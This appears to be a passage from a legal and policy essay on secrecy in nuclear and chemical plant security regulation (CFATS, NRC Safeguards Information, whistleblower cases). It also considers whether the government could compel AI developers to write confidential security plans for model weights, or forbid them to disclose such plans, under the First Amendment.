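In one version of its 60 percent claim, CISA wrote that facilities improved their "security posture" by that much, on average, to comply with CFATS. The wording suggests that CISA compared each facility's security measures before and after it met the standards. If the chlorine company scored 50 points with its old locks and 80 after adding cameras and a visitor log, its score would have improved by 60 percent, but a thief would not necessarily be 60 percent less likely to succeed.

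GAO found in a 2018 audit that the department's method of measuring performance did not show whether the program had made facilities less vulnerable to attack, and recommended that the department start measuring this. The claim is therefore evidence that companies added security measures, which is plausible given the inspections, but not evidence of how much safer those measures made anyone.

### Why the absence of attacks proves little

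Suppose terrorists would attack an American chemical plant once every 50 years on average without a security program, and once every 100 years with one. Over the 16 years that CFATS lasted, the chance of no attack would be about 73 percent without the program and 85 percent with it. So 16 years without an attack would be likely either way, even though the program had halved the average rate of attacks.

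Researchers often measure a rule's effect by comparing similar places with and without it, but every nuclear plant has to follow the NRC's rules, and CFATS covered the facilities that the Department of Homeland Security considered most dangerous. The end of CFATS in 2023 made a comparison possible, but CISA did not study the effects. Inspections and mock attacks can show that a plant follows its plan and that the plan works against a chosen scenario, but not how many real attacks the plan has deterred.

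### Congress and the inspectors general

Congressional committees can see what the public can't, including SGI and the full results of the exercises. Congress can also change the law, as it did in 2005. But committees often don't know when to look. Members learned about the failures of CFATS from the leaked memo. After that, Congress and its auditors watched the program closely. By 2019 GAO had published five reports on it and made 10 recommendations, according to Anderson (2019), a GAO official.

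Each large agency also has an inspector general, who investigates it from the inside and can read protected records. But the agency may still control what the inspector general publishes. In January 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, John Roth, released an audit of computer security at Kennedy Airport in New York. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects air travel, insisted on deleting passages as Sensitive Security Information. Roth publicly objected that similar details had appeared in earlier audits without complaint from the agency, but he published the audit with the deletions.

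### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

The SGI rule is unclear on whether guards may reveal that their colleagues sleep on duty. The question came up in 2007 at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that Exelon operated and the contractor Wackenhut guarded.

In March 2007 the NRC received a written complaint that guards were sleeping. It referred the complaint to Exelon and closed the case after the company reported that it could not confirm the problem. One of the guards, Kerry Beal, had meanwhile filmed his colleagues asleep in the "ready room", where they waited between patrols. In September a New York television station, WCBS, told the NRC about the video, and the agency sent a special inspection team.

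The inspectors confirmed that several guards had been inattentive on several occasions. They concluded that this had not significantly reduced security, because the plant had other layers of defense. Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract, and the NRC later proposed a $65,000 fine and changed how it handles such complaints.

The video had more effect than the written complaint because Exelon could not deny it. It also carried some risk, since knowing that the guards were asleep would have helped anyone planning an attack that summer. But the NRC was already investigating by the time the public saw the video.

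### The fertilizer explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, said in its 2016 final report that the volunteer firefighters had not known enough about the danger of an explosion and had no plan for a fire at the site.

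West Fertilizer held well over the CFATS threshold of ammonium nitrate but had never filed a Top-Screen, and the Department of Homeland Security said it hadn't known the company existed. The company had told state and local authorities that it held up to 270 tons of the chemical. The plan it sent to the Environmental Protection Agency dealt with a leak of ammonia gas, because that agency's program did not cover ammonium nitrate.

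The failure before the disaster was that no one compared the government's lists or explained the danger to the fire department. Secrecy was not the cause, because the site had no security plan to hide and local officials could read the essential fact in reports. Insurance, which Senator Paul would later offer as a substitute for CFATS, did not get the company's safety problems fixed either. One insurer dropped the company for not fixing them, and the company found another.

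The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced in 2016 that someone had set the fire deliberately. The Chemical Safety Board had been unable to determine the cause, and others disputed the bureau's reasoning. If the bureau was right, the worst chemical plant disaster of the CFATS years began with a crime at a site the program had missed.

In 2014 the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state should withhold chemical inventory reports from the public for security reasons. He suggested that residents could ask the companies what they stored, but residents first had to know which facilities to ask about.

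Secrecy did affect firefighters elsewhere. In 2018 GAO contacted 15 local emergency planning committees, and 13 of them, covering 373 high-risk facilities, lacked access to the secure federal system with CFATS information. GAO also found that more than 200 chemicals on the CFATS list might not appear in the inventory reports that companies send to local officials. According to Chemical Facility Security News, CISA later said that more than 90 percent of its visits confirmed that a facility was in contact with the police and fire department. Both could be true, since a facility can be in contact with the fire department without telling it which chemicals are on site.

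### The air marshal who called a reporter

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights. In July 2003, soon after warning marshals about a possible hijacking plot, the TSA texted them that it was canceling overnight missions for several days to save money on hotels. MacLean complained to his supervisor and the inspector general's office without success, then told an MSNBC reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the TSA reversed its decision within a day.

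In 2006, after learning that MacLean was the source, the agency fired him for disclosing Sensitive Security Information. It had sent the message without that marking.

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who reveal dangers to the public, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "law" meant a statute, not an agency's regulation, and that the relevant statute only told the TSA to write regulations and did not itself prohibit the disclosure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented, arguing that a statute ordering an agency to prohibit something does prohibit it.

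Section 147 also requires an agency to write the ban, so an NRC inspector who went to the press could make MacLean's argument. The government would reply that section 147 describes the protected information much more specifically than the transport statute did, and it is unclear who would win.

The decision does little for guards at private plants, because the act covers federal employees. Those guards have to rely on section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who report violations to them or to the NRC, or who testify before Congress. Section 211 doesn't mention journalists. Both laws mainly protect people from losing their jobs, and neither bars the NRC from seeking a civil penalty for disclosing SGI.

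### Neighbors who wanted a closed hearing

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group, has opposed the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California since the 1970s. When the plant's owner asked to store used fuel there in dry casks, the group wanted the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused, partly because it considered the ordinary public process unsuited to sensitive security questions.

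In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the group. It accepted that the NRC might have to keep some of its analysis secret, but ruled that this did not excuse the agency from doing the analysis.

The NRC did the study and concluded in 2007 that an attack would have no significant environmental impact, but it withheld parts of its reasoning. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see and challenge the secret material without making it public. The NRC refused, and in February 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal. The group had won an analysis of the risk but had no way to check the assumptions that decided the result.

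Closed hearings expose the secrets to more people and require the agency to vet lawyers and experts. But the NRC already lets some license challengers see SGI if they show a need to know, so the idea was not new to it. An ordinary neighbor can learn much less. The NRC's website shows whether inspectors found a security problem worse than Green at her plant, but not what it was.

### Does secrecy protect plants or hide failures?

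The argument for secrecy is that attackers plan around what they know. Lyman's article contains some evidence for this, though he was making a different point. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York and decided against it partly because the planners thought the airspace was protected. They were wrong, and an accurate public account of the defenses could have corrected them. GAO worried about the mock attacks for the same reason, since even a hint about the scenario could change the result. No attacker is publicly known to have used a leaked American nuclear or chemical security plan, but there would be few such cases if the secrecy rules worked.

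The argument against secrecy is that it also protects companies and regulators who fail. In 1998 the NRC canceled its mock attacks after the plants' poor results embarrassed the industry, and by Lyman's account it restored them only after dissenting staff went to the press. The Peach Bottom video and the CFATS memo also reached the public through leaks. In all three cases officials responded to publicity after internal warnings had failed or stalled. We can't tell from these cases how often secrecy hides failure, because we don't hear about failures that nobody leaks or internal complaints that work.

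Secrecy can also hurt a good regulator. GAO noted in 2006 that the NRC found it harder to ease public concern about the plants because it could not publish its results.

The two arguments are mostly about different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Attackers would want a plant's patrol times and alarm layout. Taxpayers wanted to know in 2011 that the department had approved no plans, which would have given an attacker little information about any particular site. GAO has published backlogs and error rates, and has even described the $37 million repair without naming the plant. The hard cases are weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed, because neighbors and attackers both have the most reason to know about them.

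## Does it violate the First Amendment to make a company write a security plan?

A nuclear plant's owner could refuse to write a security plan and claim a First Amendment right not to speak. No well-known court decision deals with such a claim against the NRC's rules or CFATS, but that may only be because no company thought it worth making. A utility that hopes to run a reactor for decades has little to gain from a constitutional fight with the agency that licenses it. An AI company might be more willing to sue. xAI has already sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data.

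The law on this question comes from cases about other kinds of compelled writing. Suppose a regulator requires a frontier developer to write two documents. The first describes a guard post where two guards watch the door to the company's model-weight storage room from ten at night until six in the morning. The second is an essay on the social risks of the company's models, including whether they might mislead voters or spread hateful views. A court would probably uphold the first requirement and strike down the second.

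### Fundraisers, pregnancy centers and social media companies

North Carolina once required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their collections over the past year had gone to charity. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988). It reasoned that making a person say something he would have left out changes the content of his speech, and that it doesn't matter whether the compelled words are facts or opinions. A company could therefore cite *Riley* even against the guard-post description, which contains only facts.

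*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) concerned a California law about clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court ruled 5–4 that the law probably violated the First Amendment, and it refused to give professionals' speech weaker protection because they hold a license. So the NRC couldn't defeat a First Amendment objection just by pointing out that the company had applied for a license.

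Both states had required certain statements in private conversations with donors or patients. A plant owner who sends a plan to the NRC doesn't have to say anything to customers. Two Ninth Circuit rulings are closer to the plant owner's situation because they involved companies that had to report to the state.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to disclose whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they had done about posts in each. Omissions could cost up to $15,000 per violation per day. The owner of X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge refused to block the law, reasoning that the reports would only state facts about policies a company already had.

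The appeals court disagreed. The judges reasoned that a company takes a position in a political argument when it explains whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation, even if its policy already exists. The option to report having no definition did not change their view, because the public would criticize a company for that too. The court applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could pass that test.

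But the judges did not rule on the part of the law that asked companies for their terms of service and a description of how they enforced them, and did not mention any controversial topic. The guard-post description resembles that part because it records what a company does. The essay is closer to the part that failed, since a company can't write about misleading voters without deciding which claims are misleading.

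The same three Ninth Circuit judges had decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) less than three weeks earlier. The case concerned another California law, which required businesses to write an assessment of each online product that children were likely to use. The business had to consider whether the product's design could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce that risk. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the law exempted the assessments from public records requests.

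The businesses won anyway. The court wrote that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State," in a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. The ruling weakens a government defense that relies on secrecy alone, because the California assessments, like nuclear plans, were confidential documents written for a regulator.

The assessments differ from a security plan in their subject. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting the law, attributed the ruling to companies' duty to evaluate how they might steer children toward harmful content. An assessment of whether a thief could get through a loading dock does not involve anyone's speech. In a later Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the same judges upheld part of an injunction against the law and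 vacated the rest.

### Writing that accompanies a duty to act

The government would reply that the NRC is regulating guards, and that the writing requirement is incidental to that. It would probably begin with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing. The Court added, however, that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from regulating commerce or conduct in ways that burden speech incidentally. For example, a ban on race discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

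*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), known as *FAIR*, is more useful because the government won and the law compelled speech. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools treated military recruiters worse than other employers. Some schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people and complained that they would have to send emails and post notices on the recruiters' behalf. The Court ruled unanimously against them, reasoning that a notice of when and where a recruiter will be is plainly incidental to giving the recruiter access.

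The guard-post description serves a similar purpose, since the regulator requires guards and an inspector can use the description to find them. The match is imperfect because a law school had to send notices for the military only if it sent them for other employers, while a plant has to write its plan regardless. But the essay doesn't fit *FAIR* at all. If the law doesn't require the company to do anything about misled voters, the essay accompanies no conduct, because the company's only duty is to write it.

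This argument became harder to make on March 31, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who treats clients only by talking to them, challenged the law, and Colorado defended it as a regulation of treatment. Eight justices sided with Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a government can't turn speech into conduct by relabeling it, and that what matters is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand.

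Gorsuch also described two situations in which a burden on speech counts as incidental. In the first, the law restricts speech because it is bound up with unlawful conduct. In the second, the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires also stops a flag burning. A security plan fits neither, because it has nothing to do with a crime and the NRC demands it because of what it contains. A company that objected to writing one would surely quote this passage.

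The government could respond by citing the same opinion, in which Gorsuch explained that informed-consent laws usually avoid strict scrutiny because the doctor's words accompany a physical procedure and usually consist of uncontroversial facts. A utility has to describe the guards at the reactor it is about to run, much as a surgeon has to describe the operation she is about to perform. His two situations also concern laws that restrict speech, so a court might not apply them to a duty to write. I expect judges to find the medical comparison persuasive for the guard post. The comparison doesn't support requiring the essay, even if that requirement appears in a chapter of the law headed "Security".

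Under the majority opinion, a government can also avoid strict scrutiny by showing a long tradition of similar regulation. Colorado failed to do so, partly because the first state bill to license counselors dated only from 1976. Compulsory business reports are much older. In 1789 the first Congress required ships' masters to give customs officers a written manifest of their cargo. Much like a description of guard posts in a security plan, a manifest gave plain facts about a business's own operations to an official who needed them to do his job.

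### Facts for customers

The government's other main argument is that a security plan is factual. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost but not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. The Court held that a state can require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

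This is a very lenient test, but it applies to commercial speech, which usually means speech that proposes a sale. It did not apply in *NIFLA* because the clinics' notices were about the state's services, including abortion, rather than their own. Nor did it apply in *X Corp.*, where the judges found that the reports were not advertisements and that the companies had no economic reason to make them, both of which would also be true of a security plan.

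Secrecy actually hurts the government here. *Zauderer* rests largely on the value of information to consumers, and consumers can't read a secret plan.

A ruling of November 9, 2026 makes the difficulty clearer. California had ordered companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change posed to them. Business groups sued in 2024. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), a divided Ninth Circuit panel treated the different disclosures differently:

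| What companies had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | Allowed for now |
| Emissions by their suppliers, customers and other outsiders | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Predictions about climate risk and business strategy | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

A description of guard posts is like a report of a company's own emissions, because both state facts about the company's operations. The essay has the faults of both disclosures that failed, because it requires the company to make predictions, many of them about how outsiders will behave.

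The comparison is limited, however, because the court considered disclosures of a company's own emissions commercial speech on the ground that investors could use the figures, and no investor will see a secret plan. Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, dissented in part and would have blocked the emissions law entirely, reasoning that facts about a company don't become commercial merely because investors find them useful. The ruling is preliminary, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) advised companies to keep preparing their first reports, which were due the day after the decision.

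### xAI and its training data

xAI's lawsuit tests the same argument on an AI company. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The duty began on January 1, 2026. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets without payment.

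Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant xAI an injunction on March 4. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between companies' models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that reproduced part of the order. MLex (2026) quoted him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which fell short of the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

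Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face and the complaint a preview of constitutional arguments to come. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Ninth Circuit to give governments substantial room to require accurate information about commercial products. CAIDP, which supports the law, reported in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply, and it expected a decision on the appeal before the end of 2026.

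A victory for California would give only limited help to a law requiring secret security plans, because Bernal's reasoning depends on members of the public reading the summaries and choosing among products. Such a law would have to rely mainly on the argument about conduct. But a secret filing would remove much of xAI's complaint, because competitors would never see it.

### When the only reader is a regulator

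An unpublished plan does not force a company to address the public, and some courts have given this weight. Even *Riley* has a passage that helps the government. The Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could collect financial forms from fundraisers and publish them itself, which would inform donors without making fundraisers recite the figures. The Court evidently thought it less harmful to make fundraisers fill in a government form than to make them read out a script.

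In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected its compelled-speech claim over the report to the agency, noting that the Commission was the only audience. Similarly, the NRC is the only audience for the security plan that a nuclear licensee sends it.

The Supreme Court has since shown that a disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if only the government sees the information. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down, 6–3, a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. It reasoned that the rule could frighten donors away even if only officials saw the names. California had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential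 forms on its website. The case was about the freedom to join and support a group, which describing guard posts doesn't threaten. The essay might be closer to the donor case, since a company could fear officials who disliked its opinions.

Taken with *NetChoice*, the case suggests that confidentiality reduces the burden on a speaker but can't make it constitutional to require a report on a subject the government should have left alone. For the guard post, the reduction may be decisive, because the company states a few facts to one reader who already has the power to inspect the site.

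### Trade secrets and the pesticide case

Confidentiality also protects the government from having to pay compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health and safety data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. Congress then let the agency publish much of the data and use it to evaluate competitors' products.

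Whether that was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed the data over:

- Before October 1972 the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until the end of September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Breaking that promise would be a taking, and the government would owe compensation.
- After that, companies knew that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell, so it had no claim.

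A government that keeps security plans secret avoids the problem because it never discloses the secrets. But it also creates an expectation of secrecy that it can't break without paying compensation. If Congress promised AI companies secrecy and later published their old plans, it would be in the same position as the agency was with the data from the middle period.

A law that required publication from the start could rely on the last part of *Monsanto*, but the Supreme Court has since read that part narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted its terms by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants, unlike permission to sell a dangerous pesticide. An AI company would argue that selling its software, like selling raisins, is not a special government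 benefit, while the government would compare the software to a dangerous pesticide.

Parts of a security plan may not be trade secrets. A trade secret normally gets its value from being unknown to competitors, while guard hours are valuable to a thief. A description of how a company arranges its computers and divides access to its model weights is more likely to qualify.

### If a court applied the strictest test

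Recent Supreme Court decisions support different answers about how strictly a court should review such a requirement. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that makes certain sexually explicit websites check visitors' ages. The law applied because of what the sites showed, yet the Court used intermediate scrutiny, a less strict test than it had applied to a similar federal law in 2004, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* points out. The government could cite this decision to argue that a rule can refer to content without triggering strict scrutiny. But the decision relied on the state's power to keep such material from children, who have no right to see it, and nothing equivalent applies to security plans.

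Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles*, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, helps the government more. Kagan agreed that Colorado had favored one side of a debate, but said that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would be a harder case, because the Court has often relaxed its review where there is no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have been even more lenient. So three justices might accept an easier test for the guard-post description, which favors no opinion. Officials could more easily abuse the essay requirement, because a regulator who rejected an essay as inadequate would be judging the company's opinions.

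A duty to describe guard posts might survive even strict scrutiny. Preventing sabotage at a reactor is a compelling interest, and preventing the theft of dangerous AI models could well be one too, although the government would need evidence of the danger. The company would argue for a less restrictive alternative, such as sending inspectors to look at the guards and write their own notes. But those notes would cover only the guards present that day, and a regulator that has to approve the arrangements in advance and later hold the company to them needs the company's own written commitment. The government does have an easy alternative to requiring the essay, because it can hire researchers to write about social risk.

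Some passages in real security plans fall between the two documents. CFATS required a company to assess its own weak points, which meant predicting how an attacker might behave. The climate ruling shows that judges can be suspicious of compulsory predictions, but an attack on a loading dock is a less political subject than climate change, so courts would probably uphold the assessment requirement. A cautious legislature could still ask mainly for facts, such as who holds the keys and how long the guards take to arrive, and let the regulator make more of the predictions.

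## Can the government forbid a company and its staff to reveal their own security plan?

Most secrecy cases concern information the government had first. A CIA officer, for example, learns the names of foreign agents from the agency, which can then ask him to keep them secret. A nuclear plant's physical security plan, by contrast, comes from the company, which hires the guards, chooses their posts, writes the plan and sends a copy to the NRC. The government then forbids the company to tell anyone else what it wrote. The same company is free to describe the guards at its office building.

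A court judging the ban would probably look to cases about people who accepted secrecy as part of a government job, people who learned something through a legal proceeding, and companies that received secret demands from the FBI. None of these cases involved secret information that the government had required the speaker to write.

### Secrecy that comes with a job

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed a promise to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. After he left, he published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without showing it the manuscript, and the government sued him. Although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in its favor in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). The Court ordered Snepp to hand over everything he earned from the book. He had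 already received about $60,000.

The majority reasoned that Snepp held a position of trust, and that a former agent who relies on his own judgment may give away something whose importance he can't see. It dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote, calling the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest, a standard much easier to meet than strict scrutiny. It added there that the CIA could have placed reasonable restrictions on its employees even if they had signed nothing. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that a book without secrets had not harmed the interest the promise was meant to protect.

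The government would quote that footnote against a former nuclear guard. But the majority also assumed that Snepp could have published safely by submitting the manuscript to the agency first. If he and the agency had then disagreed about a passage, the agency would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

*McGehee v. Casey* (1983), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, shows how the system works when an author obeys. Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, submitted an article accusing the agency of misleading the public about El Salvador, and the agency deleted parts of it as secret. The court upheld the deletions. It deferred to the CIA's judgment about the danger of disclosure, but only after checking that the agency had good reasons to classify each part. It also said that the government may not censor a former officer's unclassified information.

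A former guard would rely on that limit, since SGI is by definition unclassified. The government would reply that the danger of disclosure matters more than the label, and that section 147 requires a finding of harm similar to the one officials make when they classify a document as secret. That reply has some force, but the *Snepp* rule weakens as it moves away from intelligence work. *Constitutionality of Regulations Requiring Prepublication Clearance of Books by Former Iranian Hostages*, a legal opinion in the Knight Institute's online reading room, concluded that courts would often refuse to enforce another agency's broad rules on clearing books, even with *Snepp* as precedent.

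### Facts from a lawsuit, and facts the speaker already knew

In the 1970s two newspapers in Washington state ran 11 articles about the Aquarian Foundation, a small religious group whose leader, Rhinehart, claimed to contact the dead. He sued for defamation. The newspapers demanded the names of the group's donors to test his claim that the articles had cost the group money. The trial judge made the group hand over the names but forbade the newspapers to publish anything they obtained this way. Members had described threats and attacks, which gave the judge good cause for the ban.

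In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order barring newspapers from publishing names they had obtained through pretrial discovery. The Court asked whether the order served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary, which is essentially intermediate scrutiny. It was lenient because the newspapers had the names only through court procedures and could still publish them if they learned them some other way.

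Six years later, in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled the other way because the speaker had found the information himself. Michael Smith, a reporter in Charlotte County, Florida, had looked into alleged misconduct by the local prosecutor's and sheriff's offices. A special prosecutor called him before a grand jury, a panel that decides in secret whether to bring charges. Florida made it a crime for a witness ever to reveal his testimony, so Smith could no longer write about what he had found. The Court held that once the grand jury had finished, the state could not stop him from making a truthful statement of information "he acquired on his own".

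In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia thought that Smith could repeat what he knew, but was less sure that Smith could reveal what he had told the grand jury, because the state's own proceeding had created that second fact. Applied to a nuclear plant, this would separate "a guard stands on the roof" from "the plan we sent the NRC lists a guard on the roof". The distinction matters for grand juries, where a witness's identity can be sensitive, but it doesn't help keep saboteurs away, because they could learn about the guard from either statement.

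### Companies that the FBI ordered to keep quiet

A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can send to a phone or internet company without asking a judge. The law also let the FBI forbid the company to reveal that it had received one. In February 2004 the FBI sent such a letter to a company, which then sued under the name John Doe. The FBI later dropped its demand for the records but kept the gag order.

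The government defended the gag by comparing the company to Snepp, to the newspapers in *Seattle Times* and to grand jury witnesses. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*, Judge Jon O. Newman (2008), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the comparisons. He reasoned that Snepp and the newspapers had some relationship with the government before it restricted them, while this company had none until the letter arrived. He also thought the gag was not a typical prior restraint, because it covered one narrow subject and didn't fall on people who normally make a living by speaking. The three judges couldn't agree whether to apply ordinary strict scrutiny or a slightly milder version.

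They agreed about the procedure, which they took from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Under *Freedman*, a censor may hold up speech only briefly before a court reviews it, the court must decide quickly, and the government must start the case and prove it. The government objected that it had issued more than 40,000 requests in 2005 and could not sue over each one. Newman suggested giving a company about ten days to say whether it would contest the gag. The government would then have perhaps 30 days to go to court, and the court 60 days to rule. The burden on the government would be slight, since no more than about three recipients had ever objected.

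The court also limited how much judges could defer to the FBI. The statute made a senior official's word conclusive unless he had acted in bad faith. Newman wrote that judges could not accept an unsupported claim of danger, and that the government had to show a substantial link between disclosure and harm, in private if necessary.

The company gained little for itself. The Department of Justice decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, and the case went back to the trial judge, who found that the government had justified continued secrecy, according to the order reproduced on Cetient. In March 2010 he kept the gag on an attachment to the letter, with some exceptions.

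Congress wrote a version of Newman's procedure into the law in 2015. Two companies, CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare, still challenged their gags, but in *In re National Security Letter* (2017) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law. Although the gags had no fixed end date, the FBI had to reconsider them at set points. The judges did not need to decide whether *Freedman* applied, because the amended law already had the safeguards *Freedman* requires.

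Twitter's case was about whether it could publish how many national security demands it had received from July to December 2013, as Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023) summarizes. The FBI said the figures were classified. Companies could report only in broad bands, so a company that had received 20 letters and one that had received none would both report "0–499", as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can't Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) pointed out.

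In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the restriction under strict scrutiny after reading government submissions kept secret from Twitter (Bress 2023). Judge Daniel Bress wrote for the panel, "The government may not fend off every First Amendment challenge by invoking national security" (quoted in Fortune 2023). Twitter also argued that *Freedman* entitled it to more procedure, but the panel found that the court review Twitter had received was enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

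| Case | Where the speaker got the information | Test | Who had to go to court | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Snepp* (1980) | A CIA job | Reasonable means of protecting a vital interest | The agency, if it objected to a submitted text | Government |
| *McGehee* (1983) | A CIA job | Good reason to classify, with deference | The author | Government |
| *Seattle Times* (1984) | The other side's files in a lawsuit | Important interest, no more restriction than necessary | Nobody; a judge issued the order | The group that wanted secrecy |
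| *Butterworth* (1990) | His own reporting | Interest "of the highest order" | The witness | Speaker |
| *Doe* (2008) | An FBI letter | Strict scrutiny, or slightly milder | The government, after notice | Speaker, on procedure |
| *In re National Security Letter* (2017) | An FBI letter | Strict scrutiny | The government, under the 2015 law | Government |
| *Twitter* (2023) | FBI letters and surveillance orders | Strict scrutiny | The company | Government |

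### A company that wants to answer its critics

Suppose a television program claims that a nuclear plant couldn't stop a determined attack. The owner would like to reply that it has 14 armed responders on every shift and to describe where they stand, but their number and positions are both Safeguards Information (SGI).

The owner's best precedent is *Butterworth*. The owner knew these facts before it told the NRC, and its lawyers could argue that a duty to report them shouldn't take away its right to mention them. They could add that the government does without such a ban elsewhere, since a power company that voluntarily describes its weak points to the Department of Homeland Security can still discuss them in public. The U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to a similar comparison in *Butterworth*, noting that only 14 other states silenced grand jury witnesses as Florida did.

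The government has two good answers. First, the reason for hiding a guard's position lasts as long as he is posted there, whereas Florida's reasons for secrecy mostly ended when the grand jury finished its work. Second, the number 14 is partly the NRC's information, because the company calculated it from the size of the attacking force in the design basis threat, which the NRC supplied in confidence. Anyone who knows how many defenders a plant needs can roughly estimate how many attackers the NRC expects, and that estimate would help attackers at other plants too.

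The government could add that the company accepted secrecy when it applied for its license. Courts are wary of this kind of argument because the government usually can't require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it is free to refuse. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made health groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they wanted federal money to fight AIDS. The justices distinguished between conditions that define what a program does and conditions that reach outside it. Requiring silence about the alarms at a licensed reactor is well inside the program, while stopping the owner from criticizing the NRC would be outside it.

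So the license helps justify the rule for the company, but it can't fully justify it. Nobody can run a commercial reactor without the NRC's permission, which makes the company's consent less free than Snepp's decision to join the CIA. Section 147 also punishes people "whether or not a licensee", and those without a license never received its benefit.

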